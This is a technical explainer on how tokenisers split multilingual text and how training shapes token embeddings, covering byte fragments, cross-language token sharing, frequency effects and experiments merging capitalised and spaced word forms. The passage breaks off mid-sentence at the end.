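Unicode contains about 150,000 characters, too many for most vocabularies to include. Byte-level BPE avoids the problem by starting from the 256 possible bytes. The standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for a Greek or Cyrillic letter and three for a Chinese character. If a character is too rare for BPE to merge all its bytes, it stays split into more than one token.

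| Character | Script | Bytes (hexadecimal) |
|---|---|---|
| 言 ("to say") | Chinese | E8 A8 80 |
| ሀ | Ethiopic | E1 88 80 |
| ဈ | Burmese | E1 80 88 |

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* notes that GPT-2 splits the common character 言 into three tokens, numbered 164, 101 and 222. Token 222 is the byte 0x80, which also ends the Ethiopic letter ሀ. The two characters are unrelated and share that byte only because of their positions in Unicode. GPT-4's tokeniser still needs three tokens for more than 65% of the Chinese characters used in Japanese.

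When a tokeniser splits a character such as 言 into three byte tokens, each token's embedding is shared by every other character that uses the token. The embedding can reflect the scripts and positions in which the byte is common, but it can't represent the meaning of 言, which depends on all three tokens in order.

BPE can also merge a fragment of one character with a whole neighbouring character. Land and Arnett found 874 such tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, including one made of a stray byte and two line breaks. The most extreme case was a Thai tokeniser with a vocabulary of 64,000, where 42,831 tokens mixed whole and partial characters. Many Thai letters begin with the same two bytes, E0 B8, so that pair follows other letters very often. BPE had merged several common characters with the first two bytes of the next one. This left the next character's last byte to merge with whatever came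 after it, and so on through the word.

Across twelve single-language tokenisers with GPT-4o's rule, requiring BPE to complete each character first reduced the average number of mixed tokens from 5,193 to 183. Thai accounted for over two thirds of the original average. Compression also improved slightly, so the mixed tokens had brought no benefit.

The number of fragments varies widely among open models. Chelombitko and colleagues counted 1,361 entries that begin or end with an incomplete character in Llama 3 and 4,489 in Command R, but none in Gemma. Gemma's type of tokeniser starts from whole characters and uses single bytes only for characters missing from its vocabulary.

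### Can a character's pieces stand in for the character?

If the vectors of a character's pieces already contained its meaning, one could combine them into a vector for the whole character. Churchill and Skiena (2026) tried combining them in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*. A tokenisation premium is the average number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English translation. Under GPT-4o's tokeniser, the premium was 5.91 for Amharic, an Ethiopian language written in Ethiopic script, and 8.10 for Shan, a language of Myanmar written in a form of Burmese script.

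A language can have a low premium even if the vocabulary has few entries for it. T5, an older Google model, had a premium of only 0.24 for traditional Chinese, probably because it replaces stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" token, which keeps the token count low but loses the text. Churchill and Skiena attribute the low premium to Chinese characters in T5's vocabulary, but they counted only ten three-byte characters there.

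The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, with one token added for each character missing from its vocabulary in twelve languages and no further training. In one version, each new token's vector was the average of the vectors of the pieces that previously encoded the character. In another, it was a copy of the vector of the existing token nearest to that average. The same sentences were then run with the old and new tokens, and the model's final vectors, averaged over each sentence, were compared by cosine.

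| | New tokens in text | Average of pieces | Nearest existing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 79% | 0.624 | 0.059 |
| Shan | 93% | 0.762 | 0.193 |
| Traditional Chinese | 93% | 0.982 | 0.977 |
| Mean of 12 languages | | 0.809 | 0.644 |

For Amharic and Shan, averaging preserved a fair amount, but copying the nearest vector failed almost completely, and using the two nearest helped little. In the other ten languages, using the two nearest vectors gave exactly the same score as averaging, presumably because they were the character's own two pieces. Amharic and Shan characters probably need three pieces.

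The nearest-token method did much better for both languages when Churchill and Skiena chose neighbours by the model's final vectors, reaching 0.617 for Amharic and 0.599 for Shan. They infer that the model identifies what the pieces form as it processes them.

Averaging also discards the order of the pieces. The Ethiopic letter ሀ and the Burmese letter ဈ consist of the same three bytes in different orders, so averaging gives them the same vector if a tokeniser splits both into single bytes.

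Churchill and Skiena did not report the typical cosine between unrelated sentences or test the altered model on any task, so the cosine of 0.762 for Shan doesn't establish that the model still captured the text's meaning.

### Where shared strings come from

Two languages share an embedding row whenever the same token occurs in both. The reasons differ, and they matter for interpreting the row.

| Source | Example | Is the meaning shared? |
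|---|---|---|
| Names | "Berlin" in English and German | Yes |
| Loanwords | "internet" in English and Polish | Usually |
| Cognates (words of common origin) | "hand" in English and Dutch | Often |
| Digits and code | "7", "return" | Yes |
| Chance matches | "die", an English verb and a German article | No |
| Over-splitting | "ka", a piece of Finnish and Swahili words | No |

Languages generally need a common script to share many tokens. English "Moscow" and Russian "Москва" have no letters in common, so English and Russian mainly share digits, punctuation, code and the names written in Latin script in Russian text. Chinese and Japanese share many characters, such as 水 ("water"), even though the languages are unrelated.

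Short strings are the most widely shared among languages. When Chelombitko and colleagues labelled tokens by language, they allowed up to five languages for a token of one character, two for a token of five characters, and only one for six characters or more. They chose these limits by observation, because their language detector was less reliable on short strings. Splitting words too finely therefore increases the number of shared embedding rows but makes them less informative. If a tokeniser breaks rare Swahili words into two-letter pieces, Swahili will share much of its vocabulary with Finnish, but hardly any of that overlap will reflect shared meaning. Overlap also affects how the two languages' other tokens align, so it helps to know where the overlap comes from before using it as an explanation.

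### Tokenisers that separate languages on purpose

In a shared list of merges, one language's merges can also block another's. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (Signe, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Finnish word "aikaisemmin" ("earlier"). If separate English and Finnish tokenisers are trained and the Finnish merges are appended to the English ones, the English merges apply first. They join "e" to "m" and "m" to "in", after which the Finnish merges can no longer assemble the word. "aikaisemmin" still has a vocabulary entry, but the tokeniser never produces it, so its embedding row is never trained as an input.

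Signe and colleagues avoid this by training a BPE tokeniser on one language after another, keeping a list of tokens for each. After training on the first language, they split the second language's text with the tokeniser and continue training on the result. At each step, the program compares the most frequent existing token not yet on the new language's list with the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens. If the token is at least as frequent as the pair, the program adds it to the list, along with the pieces needed to build it. Otherwise, the program merges the pair and adds the result to both the list and the shared vocabulary. This continues until each language has a list of about 24,000 tokens.

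The Unigram method is simpler. It trains one tokeniser per language, combines their vocabularies and re-estimates the probabilities on all the text. Each language's tokeniser then gives zero probability to every string outside its own vocabulary.

In a test with 21 languages, including Sinhala, Telugu and Swahili, each BPE list in the modular vocabulary came within 4% of the compression of a separate tokeniser for its language. For Telugu, Llama 3 needed 7.4 times as many tokens as the separate tokeniser. An ordinary BPE vocabulary of similar total size, trained on the same text, compressed just as well as the modular one. The modular design's advantage is that users can load only the languages they need.

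Each language has its own token list, but languages share an embedding row when their lists contain the same string. Twenty-one lists of 24,000 tokens would fill 504,000 places, yet the combined vocabulary has only about 387,000 entries, so nearly a quarter of the places repeat a string that another language already uses. Signe and colleagues cite earlier designs that trained one tokeniser for each group of similar languages to reduce harmful sharing. Churchill and Skiena instead propose adding vectors that mark the language of the current text.

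### Predictions about clusters

If most tokens contain one script, a linear boundary should separate scripts well in almost any multilingual embedding matrix. Tokens from different scripts rarely occur in the same word, so differences in usage can push their embeddings apart without the model having any concept of a language. Separating languages within one script should be harder because many tokens, especially short ones, are shared by several languages.

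A word and its translation can be neighbours only if each has its own row in the embedding matrix. The Khmer word for "water" is probably less likely to have one than the Russian "вода", so "water" should lie near "вода" more often than near its Khmer equivalent, even in a model that understands all three languages equally well. For the same reason, a larger vocabulary should show more translation pairs among nearest neighbours, so comparisons of models have to account for vocabulary size.

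Tokens that are fragments of characters should group together, perhaps by their position in the character, and these groups should include fragments from different languages. In an embedding matrix like Gemma's, only single-byte tokens should follow this pattern.

In modular training, Signe and colleagues restrict each prediction to the token lists of the languages in the current batch, so a batch of only Finnish text doesn't lower the scores of tokens found only on the Telugu list. If languages form clusters partly because their tokens compete as predictions, output embeddings trained this way should separate less sharply by language than those of an ordinary model trained on the same text.

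## Why do related tokens move together when the model never sees their letters?

The rows of an embedding matrix start as random numbers, so before training "now" is no closer to "Now" than to "river". Training adjusts the rows in many small steps to improve the model's predictions, and tokens that people use in the same way receive similar adjustments.

### How training changes an input row

At each step, the model predicts the next token, and training measures the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The gradient is a list of how fast the error would change as each weight increased. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, so each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error.

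*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* works out the gradient for a simple network that reads one word at a time. Let *e*ₖ be row *k* of the input matrix, *w*ₓ the output embedding of token *x*, *h* the model's final vector, and *o* the token that actually came next. If token *k* is the current input, the gradient for its row is

(Σₓ *p*(*x*) *w*ₓ − *w*ₒ) · ∂*h*/∂*e*ₖ

and for every other row it is zero. The bracket is the difference between the output vector the model expected on average and the output vector of the token that came. The last factor describes how *h* responds to a change in the row, so it carries this difference back through the layers.

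In a transformer, a token can also affect later predictions through attention, so its embedding row gets a contribution from each of those predictions. If a token is absent from the batch, its row can change only through weight decay, which shrinks all weights, or through momentum from earlier steps, and neither adds information about how people use the token.

In a left-to-right model, only predictions of later tokens train a token's row in the input embedding matrix. "now" and "Now" come before many of the same words, so their rows receive similar gradients on average. In models like BERT, which predict hidden words from the context on both sides, a token's row is also trained by predictions of the words before it.

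### How fast the gap closes

A simplified case shows how this brings two vectors together. Suppose the gradients for two tokens pull both vectors towards the same point, and each occurrence of a token closes a fraction *c* of its remaining distance. After *n* occurrences,

remaining distance = (1 − *c*)ⁿ × starting distance

If the two tokens occur equally often, the gap between them shrinks by the same factor, wherever the common point lies. If one is rarer, it keeps them apart. In the following example, *c* is 0.001 and the tokens lie on a line with the common point at 0. "now" starts at 1, and the other two forms start at −1.

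| Token | Occurrences | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| now | 5,000 | 0.007 |
| Now | 1,000 | −0.368 |
| NOW | 100 | −0.905 |

The gap between "now" and "Now" falls from 2 to about 0.37, while the gap between "now" and "NOW" falls only to 0.91. The example assumes that all three forms are used identically, but "NOW" is still far away because its row has had few updates.

Real forms of a word are used somewhat differently, so their embeddings have different target points. With enough training, the gap between the embeddings approaches the distance between those points. Artificial duplicates remove this difference in use by randomly assigning each occurrence of a string to one of two embedding rows, which provides a direct test. The formula also leaves out the rest of the model, which changes during training and moves the targets.

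### What the vectors reflect first

Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, derive the updates more exactly for small networks whose weights start close to zero. Such a network at first gives every token almost the same probability. For a token *a*, the leading part of their equation then amounts to

change in *e*ₐ ∝ *r*ₐ × (Σᵧ *P*(*y* | *a*) *w*ᵧ − average *w*)

Here *r*ₐ is the frequency of token *a*, and *P*(*y* | *a*) is how often *y* is the correct prediction when *a* is in the input. The direction of the update depends on what the token predicts, and the size depends on how common the token is. So two tokens with the same distribution of correct predictions move in the same direction. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) finds a matching pattern in the early updates of other transformer weights: each token's average next-token distribution, weighted by the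 token's frequency and centred.

Yao and colleagues tested this with models that read two number tokens and predicted the result of a calculation. In the multiplication task, the token vectors soon formed clusters such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 16}, {3, 6, 12} and {5, 10, 20}. The distributions of correct answers formed the same clusters. The model had no access to any number's digits or size, so it could only have learned this arrangement from the answers.

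In another task, the sum wrapped around after reaching a maximum, as hours do on a clock, so every number had exactly the same distribution of answers. The numbers' vectors first lined up in nearly the same direction, although the model had to tell the numbers apart to solve the task. It made little progress until the vectors spread out into a ring. Tokens can therefore be close early in training because they have the same average predictions, even when they mean different things.

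The order follows from the small starting weights. Terms that depend on the token's context contain extra embedding factors, so if a typical value is 0.01, each extra factor makes the term about a hundred times smaller. This difference in size shrinks as the weights grow. In models with attention, the contributions also depend on how much attention each token receives. Ordinary language models may start with larger weights, so the stages may be less distinct.

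### Why languages and scripts form groups

The same mechanism can group tokens by language. Most documents are in one language, so English words usually come before other English words, whatever the words mean. A made-up vocabulary with only four possible next tokens can illustrate this.

| | is | and | ist | und |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| seven | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
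| Hund (German "dog") | 0% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

Suppose the four output vectors have the same length and are at right angles, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly are. The first update for "dog" is then (0.45, 0.05, −0.25, −0.25) by the equation above, which is its next-token shares minus the average share of 0.25. The first update for "seven" is (0.05, 0.45, −0.25, −0.25). The cosine between these two updates is 0.52, while the cosine between the updates for "dog" and "Hund" is −0.76. With a vocabulary of realistic size, the cosine for "dog" and "Hund" would be close to zero because the average share is tiny, but "dog" would still begin closer to "seven" than to its translation.

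The example assumes that the output vectors of "is" and "ist" are unrelated. Once those vectors become similar, "dog" and "Hund" can move together. Shared tokens such as digits, names and punctuation may help because they link the contexts of both languages.

Script clusters can arise in the same way, whatever the letters look like. If we replaced every Cyrillic string in the vocabulary list with an invented Latin string after the tokeniser had split the text, the row numbers would stay the same. Training would therefore produce the same matrix, and the former Cyrillic tokens would form the same cluster.

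Letters affect the clusters indirectly, because they determine which tokens languages can share. Russian and Bulgarian share many Cyrillic tokens, so text in either language trains the embeddings of those tokens. The shared tokens also give the two languages' other tokens some contexts in common. Latin-script tokens link English and German in the same way. A script cluster can therefore cover several languages even though the model receives no information about writing systems.

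Capitals should have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Text in capitals usually continues in capitals, so "NOW" often comes before other upper-case tokens, while "Now" usually comes before lower-case ones. "NOW" should therefore lie further from "now" than "Now" does, and closer to unrelated upper-case tokens, even if all three forms were equally frequent.

Inflected forms such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos" appear in texts on the same topics, and many of the same words follow them. They differ in grammar, since "is" often comes after the singular and "are" after the plural. Their embeddings should therefore differ slightly, in roughly the same direction for many nouns.

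### The output vectors learn from what comes before

Output embeddings follow a different rule. With a learning rate η, each prediction changes the output row of token *k* by

+η(1 − *p*ₖ)*h* if *k* came next, and −η*p*ₖ*h* if it did not

The row of the correct token moves towards the context vector *h*, and all other rows move away from it in proportion to the probability the model gave them. If the next token is "now" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, its row moves by 0.8η*h*, where η is the learning rate. If "then" had a probability of 0.3, its row moves by 0.3η*h* in the opposite direction. The row of a Russian token with a probability of one in a million hardly moves.

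In a left-to-right model, *h* summarises the text before the predicted token. Training therefore shapes a token's output row according to the text before it, and its input row according to the text after it. The text before "now" and "Now" differs more than the text after them, because "Now" usually follows the end of a sentence. The same is true of "run" and "runs", which follow different subjects. Other things being equal, output rows should therefore separate such forms more than input rows do.

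When the input and output embedding matrices are tied, each row gets the sum of both updates. Lopardo and colleagues measured the two contributions over the first 1,000 training steps of a tied OLMo-1B model and found that about 70% of the total gradient size came from the output side.

They also compared the two matrices of an untied OLMo-1B model with their random starting values. After 20,000 steps, the mean cosine with the starting vector was 0.87 for input rows and 0.56 for output rows. Input rows thus change slowly, at least early in training, and still resemble their starting values long after the output rows have changed substantially.

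Lopardo and colleagues tested whether the imbalance causes tied rows to resemble output rows by training a tied model with the input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the matrix's similarity to an untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to an untied output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the expected direction, but they are very small and come from single training runs.

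Related forms can cluster without tying. Shravan found groups of typographic variants in both tied and untied models, as one would expect if shared contexts produce these groups through either rule.

### When the structure appears in real models

Papadimitriou and Prince followed the process through 339 checkpoints, 153 from Pythia-12B and 186 from OLMo-7B. Both models have separate input and output embedding matrices. They used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether the word pairs with closer vectors are also the pairs rated as closer by an outside source, such as human ratings or grammatical labels.

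In Pythia, the token embeddings' agreement with measures of meaning and grammar peaked around 15% of the way through training. Agreement with one set of human similarity ratings nearly reached its final value within the first 10,000 of roughly 142,000 steps. Agreement with parts of speech peaked early and then fell slightly in Pythia, but kept rising in OLMo. The output embeddings gave similar results. These measurements cover only whole English words, so they don't show when language or script clusters form.

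After the peak, the rows for words with similar frequency ranks kept moving closer together until the end of training. The equation of Yao and colleagues suggests a possible reason. Many tokens come before the same common words and punctuation marks, so their updates share a direction, and frequent tokens move further along it than rare ones.

Papadimitriou and Prince then looked for the pairs whose distance changed most between step 20,000 and the end of training. The pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "neutrino" and "neutrinos", "vertex" and "vertices", and "qubit" and "qubits". The list also has two spellings of one word, "tumours" and "tumors", and a pair that differs only in case, "nous" and "Nous". They suggest that the model was still learning what these words mean, and that the two forms moved together because they mean nearly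 the same thing. The shrinkage formula also predicts a late change, because rare words take longer to occur often enough.

Pairs that moved apart changed by at most 0.176 on the distance scale, compared with 0.476 for those that moved together. Many of the pairs that moved apart combined a common word with a fragment, such as "of" and "teasp". A few consisted of two common words from the same foreign language, including the Dutch "van" ("of") and "zijn" ("to be" or "his"), and the Romanian "pentru" ("for") and "în" ("in"). Perhaps these words first moved together because they occur in the same language, then separated as the model learned their different roles. Two pairs are far too few to establish this, but the same comparison on a multilingual model could test it.

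Embedding rows also kept traces of their random starting values. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most frequent words into ten groups and compared each group's distances before and after training. Only the 100 most frequent words had lost all correlation with their starting distances. Most tokens in a multilingual vocabulary are much rarer than the thousandth most common English word, so their final positions may partly reflect their random starting values.

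Frequent words changed less per occurrence than rare ones. The shrinkage formula also gives this pattern, because later occurrences have less distance left to close. Another likely reason is that a frequent token appears many times in a batch, but training updates its embedding row only once per batch.

### Clusters of common and rare tokens

Token frequency can produce clusters unrelated to meaning. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a six-layer transformer on English Wikipedia articles and tracked its embeddings from the start of training. The rarest fifth of the vocabulary clustered first, followed by the other tokens.

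Under the output rule, a rare token's row is seldom pulled toward a context vector, because the token is almost never the correct prediction, and is very often pushed slightly away from one. The same context vectors also push away the rows of other rare tokens. If these vectors share a common direction, all the rare rows move together in the opposite direction, whatever the tokens mean. This is one way a matrix can become anisotropic.

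Yu and colleagues tested the explanation by leaving the rare rows at their starting values throughout training. They scored how evenly the vectors spread across directions, with 1 as the most even. The score rose from 0.43 to 0.84 for frequent tokens and from 0.29 to 0.74 for the whole matrix, so rare rows affected the position of frequent ones too. Freezing the rows made the model much worse at predicting rare tokens. When the researchers instead blocked only the pushes from contexts whose correct token was not rare, the model predicted rare tokens far better than with ordinary training.

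Li, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Evade the Trap of Mediocrity*, found that the most frequent tokens cluster as well. They trained a small GPT-2 model on short stories, divided its vocabulary into ten frequency groups, and measured the distance from each token to its 50 nearest neighbours. Both the most frequent and the rarest tokens were closer to their neighbours than tokens of medium frequency were to theirs. But frequent tokens also had shorter vectors in this model, which reduces straight-line distances. Cosine similarities would have shown how much of the closeness came from direction.

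*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each token's vector moves around its average position during later training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between movement and the logarithm of frequency. In EuroBERT, a multilingual model, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller version and +0.1 for the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest this may be because EuroBERT was trained to fill in text with half of its tokens hidden, or because its developers balanced the amount of text across languages. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but if the balancing is responsible, the choice of training text could reduce frequency effects in a multilingual embedding matrix.

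These pushes could produce a tight cluster in a language with little training text, such as Georgian. Comparing its tokens with equally rare tokens from other languages would help separate the effect of frequency from that of language.

### Tokens that training barely touched

Under-trained tokens are the extreme case. A tokeniser may have learned a string from text that developers later left out of the model's training data, so the string has a row in the embedding matrix but hardly ever occurs in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes "glitch tokens", which make a model respond erratically, to strings that occur too rarely to form a stable embedding. It also describes GlitchHunter, an earlier detection method that links tokens with similar embeddings in a graph and searches for dense clusters.

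*MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenisers for Indian languages, used Land and Bartolo's more direct method. The vocabulary included dummy tokens that never appeared in the training text. After training, the study averaged their vectors and searched for the real tokens nearest to this average. Because the models had tied embeddings, training still changed the dummy tokens' vectors, but only through the pushes a token gets when it isn't the correct next token. A real token whose vector ended up near theirs had probably received few other updates.

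*MUTANT* compared two tokenisers that shared the first 90% of their vocabularies. One filled the rest with multi-word tokens, and the other with more ordinary pieces of words. The multi-word version had far fewer real tokens near the average of the dummy tokens' embeddings. The last ordinary merges are for rare strings, so their embeddings are likely to get little training.

Unused tokens should look different in an untied input matrix. If a token never occurs as input, its row gets no gradient from the loss, so it keeps its random initial direction, though weight decay may shorten it. These rows should therefore point in unrelated directions, and cosine similarity would show no cluster. Straight-line distance might still show a dense one, because short vectors all lie near the origin.

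### How a model can learn spelling

A model can still learn something about the letters in its tokens, because spelling affects which tokens occur together. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) changed training text in controlled ways to find the sources of this knowledge. Two of them, the tokeniser's merge rules and the language's spelling rules, depend on how the tokeniser splits words. The other two are syntax and the meanings of parts of words.

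BPE joins frequent pairs of tokens, which affects which tokens appear next to each other. If it joins "t" and "h", the separate tokens "t" and "h" will rarely be adjacent, and the rarity of that pair carries information about both letters. Spelling rules have a similar effect. In English, "u" nearly always follows "q", so a token ending in "q" usually comes before one beginning with "u".

Parts of words can carry meaning, as "ness" does in "kindness" and "darkness". If the tokeniser keeps "kindness" whole but splits "darkness" into "dark" and "ness", the similar uses of the two words can lead the model to connect the token "kindness" with the token "ness". Syntax can also depend on sound and so, indirectly, on letters. For example, English uses "an" before vowel sounds, which gives the model some evidence about how the next word begins.

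Much of a model's knowledge of spelling may be outside the embedding matrix. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that language models could spell out single tokens when asked, then tested whether the embeddings alone contained the letters. A linear classifier could not extract them, so the study trained more flexible, non-linear classifiers, one for each of the first five characters. It still concluded that the embeddings don't store the spelling.

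Wen-Yi and Mimno found, however, that a linear classifier can separate tokens by script. The studies used different models, but the contrast fits the shared-context explanation. Script is closely related to which tokens occur together, while an individual letter is usually a poor clue to how people use a word.

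## How alike are the spaced, unspaced and capitalised forms of a word?

How close the embeddings of "now" and "Now" get in training depends on how differently people use the two forms and how often each occurs. Both factors vary at once in ordinary text, so Schäfer and colleagues separated them by first training models on artificial copies with no difference in use, and then merging the real forms.

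### Exact copies

In one experiment, every entry in a BPE vocabulary of 16,000 was duplicated, for 32,000 in total. Each time a token occurred in the training text, the model received one of its two copies, chosen at random with equal odds. The model was a 12-layer network in the style of GPT-2, trained on 1.2 billion tokens from English books.

After training, the input embeddings of two copies of a token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, with higher values for frequent tokens. When the researchers made one copy rarer than the other, the similarity depended mainly on how often the rarer copy occurred, as expected if each occurrence closes part of the remaining gap. Word2vec, a much simpler method from 2013, produced even more similar vectors from the same text, so the effect does not depend on the transformer's design.

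The model also transferred what it learned from one copy to the other. Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned it on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, using only one copy of each token and keeping the embeddings fixed. Its accuracy was 0.71 both on the copies used in fine-tuning and on the others. A cosine similarity of 0.8 was therefore high enough for the later layers to treat the copies as the same word, at least on these tasks.

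### Measuring the cost fairly

The usual score for a language model is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of the error −log *p*. Lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ordinary perplexity penalises the model with copies for having duplicate entries. Suppose the next word is "now", and both models give the word a probability of 0.2. The model with copies has to divide this between two entries, 0.1 each, because nothing in the text predicts which copy was randomly chosen. Its perplexity would be twice as high even if it predicted English equally well. Schäfer and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all forms of a token before taking the logarithm, and call the result projected perplexity.

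| | Small model | Medium model |
|---|---|---|
| Original vocabulary, all data | 21.9 | 16.3 |
| Original vocabulary, 85% of data | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Original vocabulary, 50% of data | 25.3 | |
| Doubled vocabulary, all data | 22.7 | 16.7 |

If the model had learned each copy separately, it would have had half as many examples of every token, and its score should have been near 25.3. It did much better than that, about as well as a model with the original vocabulary and 85% of the data. It would need about 17% more text to make up the difference. The medium model, which has 370 million parameters, over three times as many as the small one, lost about the same share.

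In another run, only half of the vocabulary had copies. The average −log *p* rose by 0.018 for the tokens with copies and by 0.012 for the others. The increase was largest for rare tokens, probably because their output embeddings had received too few updates to align.

### Near duplicates in commercial vocabularies

The penalty rose roughly in proportion to the share of the vocabulary that had copies, so one can estimate it for real vocabularies. Schäfer and colleagues counted how many entries would disappear if all forms of a string shared one entry. For the last column, they also merged plurals with singulars.

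| Vocabulary | Entries | Spaces | Capitals | Spaces, capitals and plurals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100,000 | 19% | 24% | 43% |
| Claude 2.1 | 65,000 | 25% | 23% | 46% |
| Llama 1 and 2 | 32,000 | 17% | 31% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 15% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 21% | 20% | 39% |

Claude 2.1 had the highest share of space duplicates in the table. It predates the models covered by Land's reconstruction, in which boundary markers replace the leading space.

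*Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2025) examines only English words with a leading space in the GPT-4 vocabulary. It finds about 24,600 of them. Ignoring capitals leaves 17,700, and also reducing words such as "walked" and "walker" to "walk" leaves 14,300.

A vocabulary in which 40% of entries are repeats is like one made by duplicating about 70% of the original entries. In the artificial experiment, that much duplication reduced data efficiency by about 10%. A real model could gain this much from perfect sharing only if "now" and "Now" were as interchangeable as the artificial copies.

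### Merging the real forms

To find out whether they are, Schäfer and colleagues trained new models in which each group of near duplicates shared one entry. They used one rule for spaces, one for capitals, one for plurals and one that combined all three. The table gives projected perplexities. Each column sums over different sets of forms, so only scores within a column are comparable.

| | Spaces | Capitals | Plurals | All three |
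|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries removed | 10% | 12% | 8% | 29% |
| Forms kept separate | 21.80 | 21.50 | 21.56 | 20.99 |
| Kept separate, 90% of data | 22.21 | 21.91 | 21.97 | 21.76 |
| Merged | 22.14 | 21.87 | 21.82 | 22.08 |
| Merged, with an added vector | 21.92 | 21.45 | 21.59 | 21.15 |

Merging the forms made predictions worse in every case. Each rule alone did as much harm as removing 5 to 10% of the training data, and the combined rule did more harm than removing 10%. The combined rule raised perplexity by 1.09, whereas it should have lowered it by about 0.2 if the forms had been interchangeable.

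Projected perplexity does not depend on which form of a word the model predicts, so the model is not penalised for failing to predict a capital. It still performs worse, partly because merging the forms removes information from the earlier text. If the context contains only "he", without showing whether it was a whole word or part of one, even a perfect model would predict the next token less well. Merged forms also share one output embedding, which has to score highly in the contexts of both.

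The embeddings of the real forms were also less similar than those of the artificial copies. The average cosine was about 0.4 for each of the three kinds of pair. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the letters that label the answers in multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, a larger and newer model. The same letter with and without a leading space had a cosine of about 0.6, while different letters had a cosine of about 0.2. Single letters are unusual tokens, so these figures may not hold for words.

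Part of the drop from 0.8 to 0.4 is due to frequency rather than meaning. The artificial copies were equally frequent, but "Now" is rarer than "now", and similarity is lower when one form is rare, even between exact copies. If rarity were the only difference, merging the forms would have helped, because the rare form would have gained all the training of the common one. Merging did harm instead, which is better evidence than the cosine that people use the forms differently.

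### Why the forms differ

A leading space often distinguishes a word from a fragment. "␣he" is a pronoun in "and he writes", but the unspaced "he" can be part of "breathe". Schäfer and colleagues randomly chose 100 pairs of tokens that differ only in the leading space and compared the first occurrence of each form in the training text. In 53 pairs the meanings were very similar, as with "writing" on its own and in "handwriting", or "wide" after a space and after a bracket. About half of the other 47 pairs had clearly different meanings, like "he". The rest were fragments too short to judge, such as "sche" in "schemed" and in "Nietzsche".

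This may explain why merging hurt here while Land and Meister's boundary markers helped a little in English and Russian. Those markers distinguish a whole word from the same letters inside a longer one.

Capitalisation preserves more of a word's meaning, but not all of it. At the start of a sentence, "Now" often introduces a new point, as in "Now, consider the second case", while "now" in mid-sentence usually refers to time. Capitals also distinguish some words, such as "May" from "may" and "US" from "us". Land and Meister cite a 2024 report by Chai and colleagues that capitalised variants have unrelated representations, but an average cosine of 0.4 suggests that this is too strong as a general claim.

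Whether two forms are worth merging also depends on the task. Differences in case and spacing help a model predict the next word, but they mostly get in the way when searching for documents. Some search systems represent a query as a set of weighted vocabulary entries and look for documents with the same entries, so "paris" fails to match "Paris" unless the system gives weight to both. *SPARSEUP* (2026) merged case and space variants in the output vocabulary of ModernBERT, cutting it from about 50,000 entries to 34,000. The average ranking score rose by about 1.5 points across 13 test collections. *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025) instead merges tokens by clustering their embeddings, partly to group forms like "What", "what" and "␣what".

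### One added vector

If merging hurts because the model can no longer tell the forms apart, labelling the non-standard forms should undo most of the harm. Schäfer and colleagues kept the merged entries but added a learned vector to the input whenever the original token was not the standard form. Under the capitals rule, for example, "Now" was represented by the embedding of "now" plus this vector, and every other merged capitalised token by the embedding of its own lower-case form plus the same vector. The combined rule used three such vectors, one for each type of difference.

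The vector recovered about two thirds of the loss for spaces and nearly all of it for plurals. For capitals, the score was slightly better than with separate entries. None of these three results differed significantly from the results with separate entries. With the combined rule, the vectors recovered about 85% of the loss, but the model was still significantly worse than one with separate entries. It also did not show the gain that merging should bring if the forms were otherwise identical.

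When a group has only two forms, the label restores all the information that merging removed from the input. Any remaining loss must then come from the difficulty of using that information or from the shared output embedding. One fixed vector has to mark both the small difference between "held" in "long-held" and "␣held" and the large difference between the fragment "he" and the pronoun "␣he". Schäfer and colleagues also suggest that the differences between pairs vary too much for a single vector.

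The experiment's model trained with the label from the start, so its later layers could have learned to interpret almost any fixed vector. The result therefore does not show that an ordinary embedding matrix contains a "capital" or "space" direction. Testing whether such directions arise without the label requires comparing many pairs of word forms in a normally trained matrix.

### A direction for capitals

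Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, compared lower-case and capitalised forms in the output embeddings of Llama 2 7B. They took 34 pairs such as "always" and "Always" and subtracted the lower-case vector from the capitalised one. They then measured how closely each pair's difference aligned with the average difference for the other pairs. The capitalisation pairs aligned much better than 100,000 random pairs did. The same was true of four sets of translations, for example "April" and "avril" for English to French. Of the 27 relations tested, only the one between a thing and its part failed the test.

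They did not use ordinary cosines, because training does not fix the angles between output embeddings. For example, the made-up vectors (3, 4) for "now" and (4, −3) for "river" have a cosine of 0. If we double the first coordinate of every output embedding and halve that coordinate in every context vector *h*, all the scores and predictions stay the same. But "now" moves to (6, 4) and "river" to (8, −3), and their cosine becomes 0.58.

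Park and colleagues replaced the usual inner product with

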